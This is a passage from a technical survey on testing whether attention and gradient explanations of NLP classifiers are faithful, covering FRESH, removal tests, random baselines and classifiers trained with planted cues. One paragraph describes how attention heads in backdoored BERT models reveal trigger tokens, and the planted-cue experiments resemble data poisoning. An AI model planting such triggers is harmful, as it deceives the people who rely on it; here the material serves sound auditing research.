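The table gives the new classifier's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) when the extractor selects a single window. SST is the same collection of short review sentences as SST-2. The Evidence Inference task is to determine from a medical trial's abstract how a treatment affected an outcome.

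| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Attention span | Gradient span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Attention has its largest lead on SST, where sentences average 17 tokens and a span has three or four. If the extractor picks the wrong phrase, the new classifier gets almost no useful information. On film reviews, a span has more than 200 tokens, and most passages of that length probably reveal the reviewer's opinion. The ranges over five training runs overlap on film reviews and Evidence Inference, so neither source of scores is clearly better on these two datasets.

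Performance suffered little when the extractor had to choose a single span instead of scattered words. Results with attention changed by at most 0.03, and results with gradients were slightly better on four of the five datasets. FRESH's scores also varied less between runs than those of an earlier design that trains the extractor and classifier together. On SST, the earlier design with single spans scored between 0.49 and 0.83, while FRESH with attention scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

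The extracted span is faithful to the new classifier by construction, because that classifier received no other text. Jain and colleagues stress that this holds even if the support model's scores are misleading. Suppose the extractor used attention and passed only the comma from the toy text to a new classifier. If commas were more common in positive reviews, the new classifier could learn to rely on them. The comma would then faithfully explain the new classifier's prediction, even though the toy classifier's prediction would still depend on "superb acting".

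A high F1 on the spans therefore shows that they contain information about the label, but the support model may have relied on other words that carry the same information. An auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use still needs to test that classifier. A developer who can replace it can use FRESH, which lowers F1 by 0.01 to 0.09 with the better of the two kinds of span.

The guarantee is also incomplete because the support model reads the full text before the extractor chooses a span. An extractor could, for example, pick a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The new classifier could then get every label right from punctuation alone, although the real evidence would be in the words the extractor left out. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't readily explain why the extractor chose a particular span, or how the new classifier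 uses the words in it.

### Whether people can read the spans

Jain and colleagues also tested the rationales with people instead of the new classifier. For 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions, three crowd workers read each rationale without the rest of the text. They chose a label, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and how easy the text was to read from 1 to 5. The table gives the accuracy of the workers' majority choice.

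| Rationale | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 0.99 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, single span | 0.92 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.50 |
| Random, single span | 0.84 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered words | 0.65 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.39 |

The workers found single spans easier to read than scattered words, especially on MultiRC. This is mostly because the words were adjacent, since a random span was almost as readable as one chosen by FRESH. Using FRESH's spans instead of random ones raised the workers' accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 on film reviews, but by only 0.04 on MultiRC. The workers were slightly more confident about the random MultiRC spans (2.85) than about those from FRESH (2.78), even though they got fewer of them right.

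## Correcting removal tests for unnatural text and for chance

Jain and colleagues also showed the workers random spans, so they could tell how much FRESH's spans helped. Removal tests on classifiers need the same control, because removing almost any words lowers a classifier's confidence. Removing words also produces text unlike anything the classifier was trained on, so part of the change in its output may have little to do with which words are gone.

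### Text with holes in it

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection to removal tests is too weak. The objection is that when confidence falls, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unnatural input caused it. They say the cause is clear for a single trained classifier, because changing the words changed the prediction.

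Their own argument is that the new prediction can depend on things the classifier didn't learn from its data. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests an explanation by replacing the word with a mask token. Every altered input is the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data, so the prediction for it depends largely on the network's random starting point and training settings. Two copies might both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but give the mask token 0.50 and 0.80. Comprehensiveness would be 0.45 for one copy and 0.15 for the other, although both learned the same thing about "superb". People expect a highlight to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but this difference comes from the starting point and training settings.

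Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a token: deleting it, replacing it with a mask token, replacing its vector with zeros, hiding it from the attention layers, and averaging the predictions over likely replacements from a language model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, removed the same random tokens in each way, and measured accuracy. Masking and hiding lowered accuracy the least. On SST-2, deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding did, and zero vectors lowered BERT's by up to 10.5 points more than masking did.

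Likely replacements produce the most natural text, but they were often more than 10 points worse than the best method. One possible reason is that they add new evidence. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ plot" with "gripping", the classifier gets a misleading clue instead of no clue.

Whether the other words are deleted or masked doesn't always matter. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, computed sufficiency for human-marked rationales with four small models and got similar scores either way. But these scores were averages over whole datasets, so differences on individual texts could have cancelled out.

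### Training on incomplete text

Hase and colleagues propose making incomplete text familiar to the classifier:

1. For every text in a training batch, add a copy that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
2. Give the copy the same label as the full text.
3. Train on both, then run the removal test on the resulting classifier.

This lowered BERT's accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

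The removal scores changed too. Each cell in this table gives the score with ordinary training, then the score after training on incomplete copies. The BoolQ task is to answer a yes-or-no question about a passage.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients: comprehensiveness | Integrated gradients: sufficiency | LIME: comprehensiveness | LIME: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.34, 0.43 | 0.44, 0.33 | 0.82, 0.75 | 0.20, 0.27 |
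| BoolQ | 0.17, 0.12 | 0.21, 0.09 | 0.52, 0.36 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.27, 0.21 | 0.01, −0.03 | 0.48, 0.34 | −0.16, −0.15 |
| FEVER | 0.18, 0.14 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.34, 0.22 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| MultiRC | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.13, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.29 | −0.05, −0.06 |

Comprehensiveness fell in nine of the ten comparisons, which suggests that part of the original scores came from the classifier's reaction to unfamiliar input. On all five datasets, LIME's lead over integrated gradients on comprehensiveness narrowed, and the sufficiency of integrated gradients improved. A test on an ordinary classifier can therefore exaggerate the difference between two methods. The experiment did not include attention. Plain gradients, summed over the coordinates, did much worse than the other methods.

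*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar remedy and checks it by masking every token. A fully masked input contains no information, so a classifier can do no better than predict the most common class. Classifiers with ordinary training did worse than that, and training on partly masked text fixed the problem. This training needed about twice as many passes through the data but didn't reduce performance, although it was unstable on two question-answering tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict the effects of changes to the input, and the model must have trained on inputs changed in that way.

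Basu and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *ICE* that extra training also changes the question. An auditor wants to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model in use, not to a version later trained to handle gaps. This objection doesn't apply if the developer includes incomplete copies of texts in the training data from the start, because researchers then test the same classifier that people use.

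### Retraining after each removal

Another remedy is to train a new classifier on the texts that remain after removal. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, do this repeatedly:

1. Score the words in every text and mask a share of the highest-scoring ones.
2. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
3. Score the remaining words with the new classifier, mask more of them, and train again.
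4. Repeat the whole procedure with randomly chosen words and compare the two performance curves.

A faithful method should make performance fall faster than random masking does. Repeated scoring matters when several words in a text support the same label. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", a new classifier can learn from "excellent" after "superb" is masked, and "excellent" should then score highly in the next round.

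Madsen and colleagues tested four methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and LSTMs with attention. Whether a method was faithful depended on both the model and the task, contrary to earlier conclusions about attention. Hase and colleagues point out that the procedure evaluates a large set of explanations together, so it can't show whether the highlight on one review is right. Like FRESH, it also tests new classifiers instead of the original.

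### Comparing with random words

Even if a classifier was trained on incomplete text, a raw score doesn't show how well random words would score. To judge the comma's sufficiency of 0.11 in the toy classifier, a researcher can keep each of the other five tokens instead. The probability of "positive" is 0.95 for "superb" alone, 0.73 for "acting", 0.50 for "a" and "plot", and 0.12 for "dull". The comma, at 0.50, beats only "dull", so its win rate, the share of alternatives it beats, is one in five. The win rate of "superb" is five in five.

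DeYoung and colleagues report random scores separately, but researchers can also adjust the score for chance directly. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the score for random words, so a value above 1 means better than chance. The ratio is unstable when the random score is close to zero.

*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) instead rescales sufficiency against an input of zeros, following a suggestion in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020). Basu and Chakraborty use an empty text in much the same way:

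retained share = (p(r alone) − p(empty text)) / (p(x) − p(empty text))

The result is 0 if the rationale does no better than an empty text, and 1 if it preserves the full prediction. In the toy example, the comma scores 0, as it should. But "superb acting" scores 3.8, because the full text's probability is only 0.11 above that of an empty text, and dividing by such a small number inflates the result. Win rates avoid this problem because they depend only on which score is higher.

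Raw scores and win rates can lead to different conclusions. Basu and Chakraborty compared them on 120 combinations of model, task and measure. They removed steps from a language model's written reasoning rather than individual words, and counted a raw score above 0.5 or a win rate above 55% as a positive result. The two measures gave different results in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was positive. For Llama 70B on film review sentences, for example, comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 20% of the time.

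### Random spans for span explanations

A span explanation should be compared with random spans rather than random individual words. Suppose a 100-word text has its evidence in one five-word phrase near the middle. Of the 96 possible five-word windows, nine overlap the phrase and one covers it completely. Five words chosen at random include at least one word of the phrase 23% of the time, but the chance that they cover all of it is about one in 75 million. Removing scattered words also leaves five small gaps instead of one large one. If removing a highlighted phrase has more effect than removing random words, the reason could be that its words are adjacent rather than that the explanation found the right phrase.

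The toy text has five windows of two tokens. Deleting "superb acting" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.26. Deleting ", superb" lowers it by 0.27, and deleting any of the other three windows raises it. "Superb acting" therefore scores better than three of the other four windows on comprehensiveness, and it scores better than all four on sufficiency.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues made such a comparison for tasks with two texts. They compared random phrases from both texts with the three highest-scoring span pairs they built from the attention of BERT-type models. When the models were given only the selected spans, they were much more accurate with the attention spans than with the random phrases. The attention spans also scored slightly better on sufficiency, but the random phrases scored much better on comprehensiveness. The number and length of the random phrases followed those of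 human-marked spans, so the phrases may have been longer than the attention spans, which would have given them an advantage on comprehensiveness.

Sun and colleagues remove the same number of tokens for each type of explanation, but their random baseline picks individual tokens even when the explanation consists of spans. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) matches random spans in number and total length, but gives them to human readers, as Jain and colleagues did with theirs. These experiments do not show whether a phrase chosen by gradients or attention from a single review affects the classifier more than a random phrase of the same length.

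A sentence of 17 tokens has only 15 windows of three tokens, so a researcher can easily test them all. For longer texts, a random sample of windows is enough. If an explanation consists of several spans, each random alternative should have the same number of spans with the same lengths.

### Deletion and infill in seven language models

Basu and Chakraborty combine random baselines with two ways of removing text. They tested seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which classify a text in response to a prompt, on 500 texts from each of four English datasets. Their procedure is:

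1. Score the tokens by gradient or by attention averaged over all layers and heads, and keep the top 20%.
2. Delete the other tokens, or replace them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. The replacement, called infill, leaves out tokens on a list of words that give away the label.
3. Calculate the retained share of the prediction.
4. Do the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens, and record how many of them the explanation beats.

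In their example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" has a 0.78 probability of being positive, and the explanation keeps "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, with a win rate of 92%. Infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", with a probability of 0.61 and a win rate of 68%. Infill keeps the text roughly the same length, but the result is hardly natural English.

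The table gives win rates in percent under deletion, first for attention and then for gradients. A random explanation would score about 50.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6, 56.0 | 44.0, 42.6 | 64.0, 29.5 | 70.8, 48.7 |
| LFM2 | 45.4, 41.8 | 50.3, 54.0 | 66.6, 45.3 | 57.0, 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2, 42.4 | 71.3, 68.6 | 86.4, 83.7 | 56.0, 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2, 46.0 | 52.5, 47.4 | 85.2, 97.2 | 47.5, 42.2 |
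| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4, 55.4 | 94.9, 91.4 | 77.3, 53.9 | 62.2, 55.1 |
| Mistral | 57.5, 47.4 | 83.8, 78.4 | 71.1, 50.7 | 51.7, 60.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2, 40.5 | 84.6, 70.2 | 63.7, 55.2 | 49.4, 39.1 |

Attention beats gradients by an average of 10 points on the short reviews of SST-2, and it does so for all seven models. On the long reviews of IMDB, the average gap is 4 points, and Basu and Chakraborty describe the two methods as converging. DeepSeek is an exception, with a gap of 14 points.

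In 18 of the 56 settings, 14 with gradients and four with attention, the explanation did worse than chance. Nine of the 18 win rates are between 45% and 50%, which may be no different from chance, since the paper's confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points in each direction. The other nine are below 45% and less likely to be due to chance. On some short reviews, the gradient was highest for an opening "a" rather than for adjectives such as "gorgeous" and "witty". The win rate in four such examples was 0% with both deletion and infill.

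Using infill instead of deletion changes some of the conclusions. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate falls from 86.4% to 42.6%. The gradient's win rate hardly changes, from 83.7% to 83.4%, though the paper's text describes it as rising. Attention and gradients therefore look about equally good under deletion, but gradients are far ahead under infill. On IMDB, infill raises attention's win rate for four of the seven models, including from 71.3% to 91.8% for Llama 3.2. Basu and Chakraborty think deleting 80% of a long review damages the input too badly for a fair test.

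Switching from deletion to infill moved five of the 28 attention settings across the 55% threshold for positive evidence. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as uncertainty about the explanation. For Qwen on e-SNLI, attention scored 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with infill, so it is above the threshold on either test.

Deletion and infill also test slightly different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that the right comparison depends on what an explanation is supposed to show. Deletion suits a moderator who wants to know how the classifier would treat a shortened post. Infill comes closer to testing whether the highlighted words would still decide the label if the rest of the post were about something else.

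The results also depend on the prompt, the share of tokens kept, the language and the model. When GPT-2 classified short reviews with five different prompts, attention's win rate ranged from 43% to 73%, and gradients did better with one of the prompts. GPT-2's accuracy on these prompts was only 52% to 74%, so some of the explanations were for predictions little better than guesses. On German texts, GPT-2's gradients beat attention by 7 points when the test kept 10% of the tokens, but attention won by 25 points when the test kept half. Across six languages other than English, attention's win rates under deletion ranged from 16% for GPT-2 in French to 83% for Qwen in German.

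The results for BERT are different. Basu and Chakraborty counted the texts on which each explanation was significantly better than 100 random sets. On IMDB's long reviews, the share was 57.4% for gradients and 33.2% for attention. On SST-2, it was 0% for both and 11.4% for LIME.

A score of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation than it seems. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper also corrects for testing 500 texts at once, so at least 50 texts must reach that p-value before any counts as significant. An explanation could therefore beat every random set on 49 texts and still score 0%.

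All these tests score individual tokens, and the top 20% can be scattered anywhere in the text, so attention's lead on short reviews doesn't show that it would select better phrases. A phrase includes low-scoring words that count toward the 20%, and a fair test would compare it with random phrases.

### Comparing different classifiers

Win rates compare explanations of the same classifier. Researchers also compare classifiers, for example to see whether a new training method makes explanations more faithful. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that removal scores can mislead in comparisons between classifiers, even when the explanations are perfect.

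They use two linear models, each with four inputs and an output of 1. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the inputs one by one, largest contribution first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations rank the inputs correctly, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer inputs.

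Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest averages that any order of removal could produce:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest averages here are 0.50 and 0.35, so both explanations get a normalized score of 1. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, because even ten words have about 3.6 million orders. For longer texts, a program builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. When keeping five, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on BERT.

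On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on twelve models and compared the rankings before and after normalization. For comprehensiveness, the rank correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. It is therefore mostly safe to compare attention with gradients on a single classifier without normalization.

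Removal scores can be misleading when used to compare classifiers, because the lowest and highest possible scores differ from one classifier to another. Edin and colleagues list Chrysostomou and Aletras's work among eleven studies whose conclusions may be misleading for this reason. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that their training penalty reduced the share of tokens they had to remove before the label changed. The retrained classifiers may have had more faithful attention, or they may have relied on fewer words. Normalizing the scores could help separate these explanations, but it doesn't make the input more natural, because the lowest and highest scores also come from masked texts.

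### Keeping the same amount of text

Instead of choosing a fixed number of top words, some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score and set the vectors of the other words to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that such tests favour methods with high average scores, because those methods keep more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept about 80 words, attention 17 and plain gradients 21. On this test's version of sufficiency, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132, attention 0.052 and plain gradients 0.087.

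Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals the target share of tokens to keep. In the toy text, the attention weights average 0.17, so keeping half the tokens on average requires an α of about 0.365. The comma then has a 64% chance of staying, "superb" 60% and "a" 34%. The ranking doesn't change, and any other method set to the same target will also keep three tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95%, measure how far the model's output probabilities move, and summarize the results as the area under a curve.

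They also introduce an explanation method, Grad-ELLM. In each attention layer, it multiplies a token's value vector by the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's result, then by a weight for the token. It sets negative products to zero and sums the rest across layers. With ordinary attention weights, this would give the toy example's "weight × evidence" column, except that "dull" would score zero. Grad-ELLM replaces the softmax weights with raw attention scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which spreads the highlight over more words.

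The table gives the corrected comprehensiveness on the two review datasets, where higher is better.

| Score | Llama 8B: IMDB | Llama 8B: SST-2 | Mistral 7B: IMDB | Mistral 7B: SST-2 | Llama 70B: IMDB | Llama 70B: SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.412 | 0.312 | 0.420 | 0.466 | 0.182 | 0.308 |
| Attention | 0.433 | 0.296 | 0.463 | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.334 |
| Plain gradient | 0.399 | 0.290 | 0.489 | 0.374 | 0.165 | 0.280 |
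| Gradient times input | 0.402 | 0.303 | 0.496 | 0.384 | 0.170 | 0.266 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.410 | 0.304 | 0.442 | 0.435 | 0.185 | 0.312 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.437 | 0.315 | 0.436 | 0.431 | 0.207 | 0.323 |

On short reviews, random scores beat attention and all three gradient methods for both smaller models. With Llama 70B, attention does best on both datasets. On sufficiency, every method in the table beats random scores for the two smaller models, and attention is slightly ahead of the three gradient methods on both datasets.

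Huang and Chan conclude that Grad-ELLM is strong on comprehensiveness, because it has the best average over five datasets for each model. For Llama 8B, that lead depends on BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 and attention 1.57. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose Grad-ELLM's number of layers separately for each model and dataset, using the same scores they report. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods without such a setting.

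The explanation methods generally beat random scores only when the target share was above one half. A highlighted phrase usually covers much less of a text, so these results provide little evidence about short spans. The test also removes words by setting their vectors to zero, which was one of the more damaging removal methods in the experiments by Hase and colleagues. Keeping the same amount of text for each method makes the comparison fairer, but the model still receives a kind of input it never saw in training.

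## Testing explanations on classifiers with a planted cue

In removal tests, experimenters infer what a classifier used from how it reacts to altered text, so a bad score can reflect a flaw in either the explanation or the test. They can avoid this ambiguity by choosing in advance what the classifier will rely on, inserting a word into some training texts and letting it determine the label. If the trained classifier follows this planted cue, a faithful explanation should rank the word first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the result as a controlled ground truth that human rationales alone can't supply.

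Bastings and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of texts, insert the cue at random positions, and set each label as the cue dictates, whatever the text says.
2. Add these texts to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue.
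5. Score the words of these texts with each explanation method and check whether the cue comes out on top.

With "#0" as a cue for "negative", the toy text might become "a dull plot #0 , superb acting", labelled negative. The fourth step is to check that the classifier uses the cue. Classifiers trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the test labels right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing but the cue could have predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

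### One token, a token in context and an ordered pair

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** "#0" means one label and "#1" means the other.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** "#0" and "#1" are both in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens alone into some original texts without changing the label, so the classifier can't succeed by relying on a single token. Real shortcuts often depend on a combination of tokens too. The "3" in "3 out of 10", for example, is little evidence about a film without the rest of the phrase.

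They measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the cue, counting the top one or two words to match the cue's length. They also measured rank, how far down the ranking a reader must go to find the whole cue. If a method ranks the two words of a cue first and fifth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 5.

Each cell in the next two tables gives the precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair. Integrated gradients start from the logit, and the brackets show the neutral input. These are the results for BERT:

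| Score | Short review sentences | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Raw average of gradient | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients (mask) | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 |
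| Integrated gradients (padding) | 0.79, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.47, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.46, 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |

The order is very different for the LSTM:

| Score | Short review sentences | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Raw average of gradient | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.59, 0.48, 0.60 |
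| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients (zero) | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients (unknown word) | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.79 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.78 |
| LIME | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |
| Random | 0.06, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.06 |

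The gradient norm almost always finds both tokens of a pair on BERT, but typically only one on the LSTM. In film reviews, a reader would have to go down to about the 50th word in the ranking to find both tokens of an ordered pair, so they would probably conclude that a single token determines the label.

A test with one token isn't enough. On the LSTM, gradient times input finds the single token in every film review, but its precision falls to 0.35 for the token in context, and finding both tokens means checking 212 words on average.

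The way a network combines two tokens may explain some of the scores near one half. A network can detect that both are present by taking the smaller of two signals. Integrated gradients then gives all the credit to the weaker signal, as in the earlier example with the values 1 and 3, and so does the plain gradient. One of the cue's two tokens therefore scores zero, although both are necessary. If the network multiplies the signals instead, both tokens get credit.

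### Why the two networks favour different scores

The residual connections mentioned earlier could explain why the gradient norm does better on BERT, but not why gradient times input, which uses the same gradients, does so much worse there.

A likely explanation is that BERT normalizes each token's vector before the first attention layer, subtracting the mean of its coordinates and rescaling the result to a standard size. Adding the same amount to every coordinate therefore doesn't change the normalized vector. This means the derivatives sum to zero, and their raw average is only rounding error. Rounding errors tend to be larger where the derivatives are larger, which may be why this score still beats chance.

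Doubling the vector that BERT normalizes also does not change the output, so the gradient has no component along that vector and their dot product is close to zero. The gradient's norm avoids this problem because it measures sensitivity in every direction.

The same reasoning applies to integrated gradients that start from zero. Every point on the path is a scaled-down copy of the real input, so all the gradients point in the same direction, and 1,000 of them give no more information than one. When the mask token is the neutral input, the path also changes the vector's direction, and precision improves or stays the same in all nine tests. The LSTM has no normalization step, so gradient times input remains informative for that model.

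### Attention on planted articles

Bastings and colleagues' LSTM has an attention layer, but they didn't test its weights as an explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested the attention weights of a similar network in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They randomly assigned labels to 12,000 beer reviews, so the original text couldn't predict the labels. Then they changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones.

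The classifier was more than 97% accurate, which is possible only if it uses the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than an even spread would give them. The cue's repetition doesn't explain this low share, because the measure adds up the attention on all the articles and would be 100% even if all the attention went to a single article.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. In the other half, Zhou and colleagues changed all the articles to "a" or "the" at random. The table shows average attention over 11 training runs, with each group's share of the words in brackets.

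| Where the cue was | Attention on informative articles | Attention on uninformative articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% (7.9%) | none in the text |
| First half | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| Second half | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) |

When the cue was in the second half, the uninformative articles got as much attention as the informative ones. When it was in the first half, one network attended almost only to the informative articles, but the other runs didn't show this pattern. That network probably accounts for much of the 15.9% average, since the standard deviation was 25.7 points.

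As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, this is probably because an LSTM mixes information between words, so it can pick up the cue without attending to the articles themselves.

Individual attention heads can be more informative. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines BERT models that an attacker has trained to respond to a trigger. A small set of heads gives trigger tokens much more attention than other tokens. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger would first have to find these heads, and averaging over all 144 could hide the pattern.

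Zhou and colleagues tested gradients only on images, where none of their five saliency methods consistently assigned nearly all the importance to the planted region. They also tested classifiers that select some words and then read only those. These classifiers found the articles almost perfectly in the simple version. In the harder version, they sometimes selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones, so a reader would see words that had no influence on the label.

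### Cues that form a phrase

The two-token cues in the Bastings experiment could be up to 50 tokens apart, so no short span could cover them. An actor's name is a better test for span explanations. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted names in film reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify them. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Together they were in about 0.3% of the training set, but they had a large effect on accuracy:

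| Reviews | With the "positive" name | With the original name | With the "negative" name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When planted names were in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even a name that matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues scored each name by the sum or the maximum of the absolute values of its token scores. They then checked how well this score separated the planted name from a random name in the same reviews. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), both did better than integrated gradients at every frequency of the cue. HTA selects the attention heads that push the output strongly towards one label. For each token, it multiplies the attention weight by the evidence for the label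 in the token's value vector, much like "weight × evidence" in the toy. HTA needs one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000.

The choice between sum and maximum made little difference. The sum was usually better for HTA, and the maximum was sometimes better for LIME and integrated gradients. But the random names had as many tokens as the planted ones, so this test couldn't reveal the sum's bias towards long spans. That bias matters to an auditor who doesn't know the cue, because they have to compare spans of different lengths.

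HTA also shows why a highlight should cover the whole phrase. In the rating "4/10", it scores "10" higher than "4" because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the full rating is available only at "10". The score correctly shows where the model can first use the rating, but a reader who sees only "10" might think the review was enthusiastic. When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads that HTA had selected, the average accuracy loss from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6, which is separate evidence that those heads carried the cue's effect.

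Measures that require exact token matches can be too strict for spans. Kamp and colleagues found that punctuation made up roughly 10% of the top four tokens for integrated gradients and gradient times input. Nearly every text in their data ended in full stops, so punctuation was unlikely to be a shortcut. They suggest that these methods may detect roughly where the evidence is without identifying the exact word. If a method highlights only the comma next to a planted name, its token precision is zero, but a three-word window might still include most of the name. A test of span explanations should therefore measure how much of the cue the chosen span covers and how many other words it includes.

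### Known answers for the criteria

Experimenters can also use known answers to test the criteria for judging explanations. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) measured how often a criterion gives a faithful explanation a better score than an unfaithful one. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites their comparison as a reason to use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did better than four other criteria. But the unfaithful explanations in that comparison were random word scores, so a criterion that did well may still not show whether attention or a gradient is more faithful.

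In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created more realistic unfaithful explanations for language models that explain their answers in writing. They edited two copies of a model so that the first treats Rihanna as a researcher and the second treats her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not the second.

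One study tested seven criteria for identifying faithful explanations on four tasks with two models. No criterion beat the 50% expected from guessing on every task with both models. The most reliable one checks whether the answer changes when the written reasoning is reworded, and it did significantly better than guessing in five of the eight task-model pairs. Another compares the words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. On an analogy task, it identified the faithful explanation 94% of the time for one model and 32% for the other.

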